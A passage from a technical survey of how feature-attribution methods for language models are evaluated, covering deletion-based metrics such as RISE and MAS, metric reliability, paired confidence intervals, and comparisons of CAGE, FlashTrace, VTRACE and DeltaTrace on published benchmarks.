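| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
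| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Zhou and Shah argue that the search result is a good explanation and that developers should use it, because if a high score means that an explanation is faithful, they see no reason to prefer a method that scores lower. With a beam of one, the search beat LIME on the combined score (0.697 against 0.649) in less than a tenth of the time. They call the idea a duality between definitions and evaluations, because any metric defines an explanation (the one that maximizes it) and any explanation method defines a metric (closeness to its output).

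The main objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The search might find words that happen to change the model's output only in one particular perturbed sentence. Zhou and Shah tested for this by adding noise to the rankings, since a ranking that depends on such accidents should get much worse when its order changes. The search's ranking got worse slightly faster than the others but remained the best. It also required the fewest deletions to flip the classifier's decision, an average of 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME.

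These checks are reassuring but not independent, because they also delete words from the same classifier's input. The planted sentences are a better check, and their results are mixed. The search ranked first when only positive reviews had planted sentences and fourth when both labels did. In the second case, plain gradients recovered more of the planted words than the search did, even though their comprehensiveness was less than half the search's. Hase and colleagues' experiment with classifiers trained on gaps also suggests that a search may partly exploit a model's reactions to unfamiliar input.

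The search finds, exactly or nearly, the order of removal that destroys the prediction soonest under a given scheme. Someone who wants to know that order can use the result as an explanation. But its score isn't evidence of anything else, since the search would reach a high score whether or not the model had used those words in the intact text. Other evidence has to come from a test that the search cannot optimize. Planted facts provide such a test because, as Zhou and Shah point out, only the evaluator knows where they are.

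MAS can be optimized in a similar way. Zhou and Shah's search produces only a ranking, but a developer could run the deletion test in that order and set each unit's attribution to the fall its deletion caused. The alignment penalty would then be zero, as it is for the matching attribution in the four-sentence example, as long as no fall is larger than the one before it.

Choosing a method's settings by its RISE score is a weaker version of the same search, so developers should report results on prompts they did not use for tuning. Liang and colleagues' main results include their development examples, eight from each of two tasks. These are less than a tenth of each task's examples, so their direct effect on the averages should be small.

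### Whether different prompts favor the same method

One method can have a better average score even if another scores better on many prompts. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied this with measures from psychological testing. They distinguish *validity*, whether a metric measures what it should, from *reliability*, whether it gives consistent results. It is hard to check validity, but not reliability, without knowing the true attributions.

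Their first measure, inter-rater reliability, treats each input as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between these rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are random, and negative when they systematically disagree. With only two methods, many inputs and no ties, the formula reduces to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the first method scores better. If one method scores better on 75% of the inputs, alpha is only 0.25. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. One of the two methods would have to score better on about 90% of the inputs for alpha to reach that level.

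They tested one image classifier on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using four attribution methods and an edge detector as a baseline. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, for deletion of the 100 most relevant pixels with the dataset's average color as the replacement. Alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, because the edge detector had consistently ranked low. A weak baseline can therefore make a metric look more reliable than it is at telling the attribution methods apart. With random colors as the replacement and no edge detector, alpha was 0.13.

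A low alpha means that the method with the best average score is a poor guide to which attribution to trust for the next input. The metric is not necessarily at fault, because one method may really be more faithful on some inputs and less faithful on others. A high alpha does not prove that the metric is valid, and the higher values that Walker and colleagues reported for MAS may come partly from its density curve. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more consistent, but this does not help someone who has to explain an existing model.

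*Inter-method reliability* is whether the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together across inputs. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Spearman's correlation between each pair of methods, which averaged 0.47 to 0.67 for deletion of the most relevant pixels. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues that the scores should correlate because every method is explaining the same model. However, a metric that ignored the attribution and measured only how easily an input is disrupted would get a perfect correlation, so a high value mostly shows that some inputs are harder than others for every method.

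*Internal consistency* means that different metrics agree about the same method's attributions. Tomsett and colleagues compared deleting the most relevant pixels first with deleting the least relevant first. The latter is an insertion test in reverse if it continues until every pixel is deleted. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, was among the best when the least relevant pixels were deleted first. It gives low relevance to large areas of even color, and replacing those areas removes little information.

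Across images, the two tests' scores correlated positively for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. These seem to be the raw scores. If so, the positive correlations suggest that the tests disagree, because a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and bad when the least relevant are. Both tests may partly measure how sensitive the classifier is to any deletion from a given image.

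Tomsett and colleagues stress that their figures come from one model and one dataset and only illustrate what can go wrong. Gevaert and colleagues extended the work to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, and found that results on one dataset may not hold on another. So a ranking from short factual questions may not apply to mathematics problems.

### Testing a difference between two methods

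Because prompts differ so much in difficulty, an evaluator should run both methods on the same prompts, with the same responses, units and removal scheme, and subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt. If one method runs out of memory on the longest prompts, the evaluator should leave those prompts out for both. The table shows made-up RISE deletion scores for two methods on five prompts.

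| Prompt | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.016 |

A paper that reported 0.40 ± 0.24 and 0.36 ± 0.23 would make the methods look indistinguishable, although B scores better on every prompt. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from prompt to prompt. It does not shrink as the evaluator adds prompts, so it does not measure the uncertainty of an average. The uncertainty of the mean difference is its standard error, $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of prompts. Here it is about 0.007, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.06 for A's disadvantage.

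Pairing helps because the methods' scores tend to rise and fall together. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between the methods' scores,

$$s_d^2=s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_As_B.$$

If two methods' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.67, the highest in the range for Tomsett and colleagues' deletion scores, a paired comparison needs a third as many prompts as one that uses different prompts for each method.

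Liang and colleagues report averages without confidence intervals. On VT-H2-C3, DeltaTrace's lead over FlashTrace is 0.0314 across 100 prompts, so a 95% confidence interval would exclude zero if the differences between the two methods' scores on each prompt had a standard deviation below about 0.16. On a longer variable-tracking task, VT-H10-C1, the lead is 0.0024, and the standard deviation would need to be below about 0.012. The second lead is much less secure, but readers cannot check either without the scores for each prompt.

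Areas under curves often have skewed distributions, so on small samples a bootstrap confidence interval is safer than one calculated from a formula. The evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random with replacement, keeps the two methods' scores for each prompt together, and records the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions (Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000), the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. Questions about the same passage are not independent, so the evaluator should draw them as a group. Comparing eight methods involves 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% level an average of one or two pairs would appear to differ even if no real differences existed.

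A narrow interval around the mean difference doesn't mean that one method is better on most prompts. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues had very narrow intervals for the mean scores, but the scores for individual images varied widely. The share of prompts on which each method wins is therefore worth reporting beside the mean difference and its interval.

The random baseline needs several orders per prompt, because a single order can score far from the average by chance. On the toy model $f_2$, the scores of random orders have a standard deviation of about 0.17 around their average of 0.50. Averaging ten orders reduces this to about 0.055, and averaging 100, as Tomsett and colleagues did, reduces it to about 0.017. For a dataset average, a few orders per prompt are enough because the variation also averages out across prompts. Judging whether an attribution beats chance on a single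 prompt takes many more orders.

Deletion and insertion scores should each have their own comparison and interval. In Zhou and Shah's results, LIME beats SHAP by 0.071 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Almost all of that lead comes from comprehensiveness, the deletion side, where LIME scores 0.682 and SHAP scores 0.612. On sufficiency, the insertion side, their scores are nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

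## What published language-model evaluations show

Four papers published between December 2025 and October 2026 each use RISE and MAS to evaluate a new attribution method for models that write long responses. Each new method got the best scores in most or all of its tests. But its developers also chose the prompts, competing methods and test details, so the results need independent checks. Later teams have tested some of the earlier methods, and some prompts contain evidence whose location the evaluator knows, so an method's scores can be compared with where the evidence actually is.

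### Following influence through the response

A model that reasons before it answers bases its answer partly on text it has already written. An attribution that measures only the direct link from the prompt to the answer misses the prompt's indirect influence through that text. CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE are designed to correct this by also counting the prompt's influence on earlier parts of the response.

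CAGE (December 2025) extends an existing attribution method. It uses that method to score how much each response sentence drew on every earlier sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to the explained sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* compares each existing method with and without the paths, so the two versions differ only in that respect. It tests five existing methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 500 examples from each of three datasets: arithmetic problems, MoreHopQA and a task of listing claims from Wikipedia.

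CAGE had the better score in all 120 comparisons, 40 in each of the two main tables and 40 in the appendix. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets. The comparisons are not independent, because RISE and MAS score the same 60 pairs of attributions and every method is tested on the same prompts. Even so, a better score in all 60 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. The margins vary widely. With Qwen 3 8B, CAGE improved the RISE score of ReAGent on arithmetic problems from 0.202 to 0.149, but it improved the score of Context Length Probing on the Wikipedia claims only from 0.185 to 0.184. Context Length Probing, as used here, replaces one sentence at a time and measures how far the model's whole distribution of predictions shifts.

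The reason for CAGE's gain is less clear. The paper does not specify whether the test scored only the explained sentence or the whole response. If it scored the whole response, CAGE had an advantage on the arithmetic problems, because only CAGE's scores included the prompt's effect on the working. The gain does not seem to depend much on the rescaling. On 100 MoreHopQA prompts with Qwen 3 8B, dropping it worsened CAGE's RISE score from 0.186 to 0.212 when CAGE used perturbation, but slightly improved the score, from 0.351 to 0.346, when CAGE used gradients weighted by attention.

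FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) extends Information Flow Routes, a method that estimates, layer by layer, how much smaller a token's internal vector would be without each earlier token's contribution. FlashTrace first sums the vectors of all the tokens it has to explain, so one pass covers a span of any length. It then repeats the calculation with the important reasoning tokens as the target, which traces their importance back to the prompt.

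Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace mainly on Qwen3-8B. Their released data contain 100 prompts for each of ten synthetic tasks from RULER, a benchmark of long prompts, as well as 48 HotpotQA questions, 95 MoreHopQA questions and 100 mathematics problems from MATH. FlashTrace had the best RISE score of six methods on 12 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on seven. Its lead over Information Flow Routes was large on HotpotQA (0.033 against 0.074), moderate on MoreHopQA (0.128 against 0.146) and small on MATH (0.348 against 0.354). It also led on Llama 3.1 8B, where it averaged 0.171 on the RULER tasks, against 0.206 for Information Flow Routes.

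Summing the vectors saves time but reduces accuracy somewhat. A version that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 on MoreHopQA, about 10% better than FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

The result for code is harder to accept as it stands. On the 133 Python exercises, FlashTrace scored 0.013 and Information Flow Routes about 0.71. Pan and colleagues say the competing attributions explained only the final line of code, while FlashTrace explained all of it, so much of the gap may come from the choice of target. The usual procedure also cannot produce a score of 0.013, because a rescaled curve starts at 1 and its area is therefore at least 0.025 with 20 equal steps and the trapezoidal rule. The test on code must have used smaller steps, another area rule or special treatment of failed curves.

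VTRACE (September 2026) is for models that take images and text. It subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens or all text tokens from each earlier token's contribution, and measures how closely the result matches the change that token helps to make at a later token. Like CAGE, it then adds up every direct and indirect path. Finally, it rescales the image scores so that the balance between image and text matches the effect of masking each.

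*Tracing the Evidence* compares VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of questions about images. The four sets with stated sizes have 900 to 1,500 questions each. With Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had the best RISE score on every set for both insertion and deletion, whether or not question tokens could be removed (24 comparisons in all). When they could be removed, its average insertion score was 7.1% better than that of the strongest competitor on each set, and its deletion score was 18.0% better. Its advantage on MAS was larger, at 18.4% for insertion and 29.6% for deletion. VTRACE also led on a smaller Qwen model and on InternVL3.5-8B.

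Most of VTRACE's advantage depends on the indirect paths. Without them, its average deletion score when question tokens could be removed worsened from 0.187 to 0.273, behind several competitors. The final rescaling accounts for roughly a third of VTRACE's lead, since removing it worsened the score to 0.200 and the strongest competitors averaged about 0.222. This step is suspect because it measures the probability of the response after replacing tokens with padding, much as the test does.

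VTRACE scored about the same when the model's answer was correct (0.171) as when it was incorrect (0.176), again on deletion with removable question tokens. This is consistent with the premise behind RISE and MAS, which does not require a correct answer.

### Dividing up the whole change in probability

DeltaTrace (October 2026) divides up the same change that the deletion test measures, which is the change in the fixed response's log-probability from the original prompt to the emptied one. It works backward through the network, splitting this change at each operation among the inputs that changed, and ends with a signed score for each prompt token.

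Liang and colleagues used all 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. They computed RISE from signed attribution scores and MAS from only the positive ones. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. Its largest RISE improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH, where it scored 0.2321 against 0.3487. On a variable-tracking task, its RISE lead was negligible, at 0.1013 against 0.1018 for Information Flow Routes.

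DeltaTrace also scored better than FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that uses a kind of running memory in place of some attention layers. It did better on nine tasks for RISE and on 12 for MAS, and its lead on MATH was again large (0.2638 against 0.3777). Seeing the same pattern in a model with a different design makes it less likely that the result is specific to Qwen3-8B, although both tests used the same prompts.

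### What other teams found

Each paper's comparison includes methods from other teams, which partly checks the earlier results. *Tracing the Evidence* provides an encouraging check on FlashTrace by comparing it with Information Flow Routes on different data and a different model from those Pan and colleagues used. When question tokens could be removed, FlashTrace had better RISE insertion and deletion scores than Information Flow Routes on at least five of the six benchmarks. On MMStar, for example, FlashTrace scored 0.204 on deletion, where lower is better, and Information Flow Routes scored 0.222.

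Other rankings differ between evaluations. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backward from the output through the network, had a worse RISE score than Information Flow Routes on all 13 of Pan and colleagues' text tasks. In *Tracing the Evidence*, AttnLRP had the better deletion score on five of the six benchmarks when question tokens could be removed. The two evaluations differed in model, data, scored quantity and token replacement, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order.

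Liang and colleagues report RISE and MAS scores for the earlier methods on Qwen3-8B that match Pan and colleagues' scores to about 0.001. They do not state whether they reran those methods or copied the results, so the match may not be a replication. Their FlashTrace results on Qwen3.5-9B are new, but they developed a competing method. None of the three later comparisons includes CAGE.

### Relevant sentences in arithmetic problems

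The relevant sentences in the CAGE evaluation's arithmetic problems are known because each prompt mixes the sentences of the original problem with copies of the distractor "Unrelated sentence." An attribution should give its credit to the original sentences. The paper measures this by *attribution coverage*, the fraction of original sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts as covered if it receives between 12.5% and 37.5% of the total.

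CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. One exception was Llama 3 8B with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

| Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B | Without CAGE | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| RISE deletion (lower is better) | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| MAS deletion (lower is better) | 0.603 | 0.508 |
| Coverage (higher is better) | 0.160 | 0.151 |

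The fall in coverage is probably noise. It was measured on 250 prompts, and a 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if the per-prompt differences between the two versions had a standard deviation below about 0.07. Gaining or losing one sentence in a three- or four-sentence problem changes coverage by at least 0.25, so the standard deviation could be that small only if the two versions tied on almost every prompt. The MAS improvement, measured on 500 prompts, is far too large to be noise.

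MAS improved by 0.095, while coverage stayed very low and barely changed. RISE improved by only 0.017, so most of the change in MAS came from the alignment penalty. CAGE brought the score sizes closer to the response curve without spreading credit more evenly over the relevant sentences.

That combination does not necessarily mean that MAS is wrong, because coverage can give an accurate attribution a low score. Suppose an answer depends mostly on the final question, and an accurate attribution gives the four original sentences 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Coverage is zero because none of these shares lies between 12.5% and 37.5%, even though the distractors received nothing. Coverage also counts every original sentence as evidence, including any that the solution does not need.

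Comparing methods on the same model shows a clearer conflict between RISE and coverage. On Qwen 3 8B with CAGE, Integrated Gradients had the best coverage of the five methods (0.580) but the second-worst RISE score (0.196). ReAGent had the best RISE score (0.149) but coverage of only 0.436. On Llama 3 8B, both gradient-based methods did badly on coverage and on RISE. A good RISE score was therefore a reasonable guide to coverage on Llama 3 8B but a poor one on Qwen 3 8B.

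### Planted evidence: more of it found, but a worse RISE score

The needle tasks from RULER hide sentences in a long text, and each sentence pairs a key with a number. In the multi-query tasks, the model must give the numbers for two, four or eight different keys. In the multi-value tasks, it must give all two, four or eight numbers for a single key. *Recall* is the share of tokens in the relevant hidden sentences that an attribution ranks among its top 10% of removable tokens. Each cell of the table gives Liang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, with FlashTrace first and DeltaTrace second.

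| Task | Recall (higher is better) | RISE deletion (lower is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two queries | 46.3%, 67.2% | 0.0682, 0.0723 | 0.1628, 0.1176 |
| Four queries | 39.6%, 47.2% | 0.1134, 0.1448 | 0.1937, 0.2011 |
| Eight queries | 7.7%, 13.6% | 0.3519, 0.4286 | 0.4271, 0.6047 |
| Two values | 53.5%, 77.8% | 0.0686, 0.0597 | 0.1569, 0.1046 |
| Four values | 49.4%, 56.8% | 0.0704, 0.0587 | 0.1605, 0.1058 |
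| Eight values | 19.5%, 25.2% | 0.1828, 0.1159 | 0.2477, 0.1717 |

DeltaTrace has higher recall on all six tasks, but FlashTrace has the better RISE score on all three multi-query tasks. The same split appears on Qwen3.5-9B, where the RISE scores with eight queries are 0.3704 for FlashTrace and 0.4028 for DeltaTrace.

Liang and colleagues let FlashTrace step back through the reasoning three times when they measured recall but only once when they measured RISE. This difference does not explain the conflict, because FlashTrace with one step also recovered less than DeltaTrace in Pan and colleagues' results (48.3%, 41.3% and 7.5% on the three multi-query tasks). Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap with eight queries, because a 95% interval would include zero only if the differences on the 100 prompts had a standard deviation above about 0.39, which is implausible for scores between 0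 and 1. The gap with two queries is only 0.0041 and could easily be chance.

Another possibility is that the model relied on text that recall does not count. The question in a multi-query task lists the keys, and a response usually repeats them. If the question is removable, deleting it makes those repetitions improbable and improves the RISE score without adding to recall. The results with eight queries suggest that the methods rank text outside the planted sentences high. FlashTrace put 7.7% of the planted tokens in its top 10%, and Information Flow Routes put 1.2% there, while a random ranking would put about 10% there.

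Results on the variable-tracking tasks also support this. In the task with three parallel chains of assignments, Pan and colleagues ranked every prompt token and took the top 10%, and Information Flow Routes recovered 13.6% of the evidence. Liang and colleagues also took the top 10% but ranked only the tokens of the passage, and the figure rose to 81.2%. FlashTrace rose only from 69.8% to 72.4%. Other settings may also have differed, but the most likely reason for the larger rise is that most of the tokens Information Flow Routes had ranked highest came from the question or the instructions. The change reversed the order of the two methods, so scoring against known evidence does not produce a single fixed ranking either.

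Redundancy within the planted sentences could also make recall and RISE diverge. Duplicate facts are probably not the cause, since the numbers are arbitrary and each sentence supplies its own. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens has eight planted sentences of 20 tokens, and seven tokens in each are the digits of the number. An attribution that ranks all 56 digits first, followed by irrelevant text, has a recall of 35%, and deleting the top-ranked 10% of tokens removes every number. An attribution that ranks five complete sentences first has a recall of 62.5%, but three numbers remain after the same deletion. The second attribution therefore has higher recall but a worse deletion curve, even though both measures are working as intended. The real figures with eight queries are much too low for this to be the whole explanation.

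The fixed response alone seems less likely to be the cause. DeltaTrace explained exactly the text that the test scored, while FlashTrace started from the answer, so the difference in targets should have helped DeltaTrace. Still, scoring the whole response gives weight to copied keys and connecting words as well as to the numbers. If that weighting favored FlashTrace, its advantage should disappear when an evaluator scores only the first mention of each number.

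The remaining explanation is a fault in the metric, such as a fall caused by garbled text. A fault that affected every needle prompt alike would not fit the results, since DeltaTrace wins on RISE whenever the question names a single key. The cause must differ between the multi-query and multi-value tasks or depend on which tokens each method removes first. The length of the question is an obvious candidate, but disruption that varies with the ranking would also fit. The published averages cannot separate these two explanations, but an evaluator could try to do so by keeping the question fixed, scoring only the numbers, and repeating the test with a second replacement token.

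The conflict also appears on HotpotQA, so it is not limited to multi-query prompts. Recall here is the share of questions for which an attribution finds every supporting sentence while selecting at most 30% of the passage. AttnLRP had the highest recall, with 42 of the 48 questions, but the worst RISE score of the seven methods (0.1548). FlashTrace had the second-best RISE score (0.0331) but found all the support for only 36 questions. DeltaTrace did well on both, with 41 questions and a RISE score of 0.0275. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, AttnLRP explained only the answer, which may have helped it find the supporting facts and hurt it in a test that also scored the reasoning.

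*Tracing the Evidence* has no comparable check, because nobody has labeled which image regions each response depended on. In one example, the relevant detail is an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence and second after VTRACE added the indirect paths, but a single chosen example is weak evidence. The paper also uses VTRACE in training, by giving extra weight to the response tokens it ranks highest. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 63.99% with ordinary training to 65.27%. That result does not depend on a deletion curve, but it concerns tokens in the response, whereas RISE and MAS test the ranking of the input.

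### When RISE and MAS favor different methods

On the two-query task, RISE and MAS disagree about which method is best.

| Two-query task, Qwen3-8B | RISE deletion | MAS deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.0682 | 0.1628 | 0.0946 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.0723 | 0.1176 | 0.0453 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.0747 | 0.1397 | 0.0650 |

FlashTrace ranks first of the three methods on RISE and last on MAS. The MAS scores are further apart, but the RISE scores are so close that the three methods may rank the tokens equally well. If they do, there is little real disagreement about the order of the tokens, and MAS distinguishes the methods by the sizes of their attribution scores.

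FlashTrace's averages imply that it spreads attribution over more tokens than the fall in the response score justifies. The starting point of a 20-step curve accounts for 0.025 of the RISE area, which leaves 0.043 for the later steps. When attribution is too concentrated, the density curve lies below the response curve by at most the response score, so excessive concentration can add at most 0.043 to the penalty. The total penalty is at least 0.095, so more than half of it comes from steps at which too much attribution remains.

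RISE and MAS rank FlashTrace and Information Flow Routes differently on five of the 13 tasks. These are the two-query and four-query tasks, the two-value and four-value tasks, and one variable-tracking task. On all five, FlashTrace has the better RISE score and Information Flow Routes has the better MAS score. Recall does not help decide between the two scores on the two-query task, where the methods recover almost the same amount of evidence (48.3% for FlashTrace and 47.1% for Information Flow Routes in Pan and colleagues' results). Recall also cannot test the sizes of the attributions.

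RISE and MAS can also give conflicting results when the units are sentences. On MoreHopQA with Llama 3 8B, CAGE had a better RISE score with perturbation than with ReAGent (0.307 against 0.319) but a worse MAS (0.458 against 0.439). Yet whenever CAGE improved on the method it was built on by one score, it also improved by the other. Large improvements in a ranking tend to show up in both scores, and conflicting results are more common when the rankings are about equally good.

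### Which numbers can be compared

The four evaluations differ in what they scored, what they removed and what they put in its place.

| Method introduced | Response score | What the test removes | Replacement | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | "output probability"; text and formula unspecified | whole prompt sentences | end-of-sequence tokens | deletion |
| FlashTrace | whole response; described as a joint probability | prompt tokens, in 5% blocks | end-of-sequence tokens | deletion |
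| VTRACE | whole response; geometric mean | image regions, with or without question tokens, in up to 20 groups | blurred image regions and padding tokens | deletion and insertion |
| DeltaTrace | whole response and its end-of-sequence token; summed log-probability | context and question tokens, in 20 steps | end-of-sequence tokens | deletion |

FlashTrace's and DeltaTrace's results on Qwen3-8B are directly comparable on the 13 tasks they share, because both use the same prompts, stored responses and deletion test. Those tasks do not include the code exercises. VTRACE's results are comparable with those of the other methods in the same paper if both use the same benchmark and the same choice of removable tokens. CAGE's results are comparable only within its own tables.

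On MoreHopQA with Qwen 3 8B, perturbation without CAGE has an average RISE score of 0.305 on the 500 examples in the main results and 0.241 on the 100 examples in the additional experiments. The gap is several times what random sampling would normally produce, so probably either the 100 examples were easier or some setting had changed.

Comparing RISE scores between papers can also be misleading on MoreHopQA. Context Length Probing scores 0.249 on Qwen3-8B in both the CAGE and the FlashTrace evaluations, but this is not a replication, because CAGE removed sentences and FlashTrace removed blocks of tokens. ReAGent scores 0.307 under the first test and 0.265 under the second. The difference in tests also explains part of the gap between FlashTrace's own score of 0.128 and the worse score of 0.230 that CAGE achieved with perturbation. A curve with ten sentences cannot have an area below 0.05,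 which is twice the minimum for a curve with 20 blocks.
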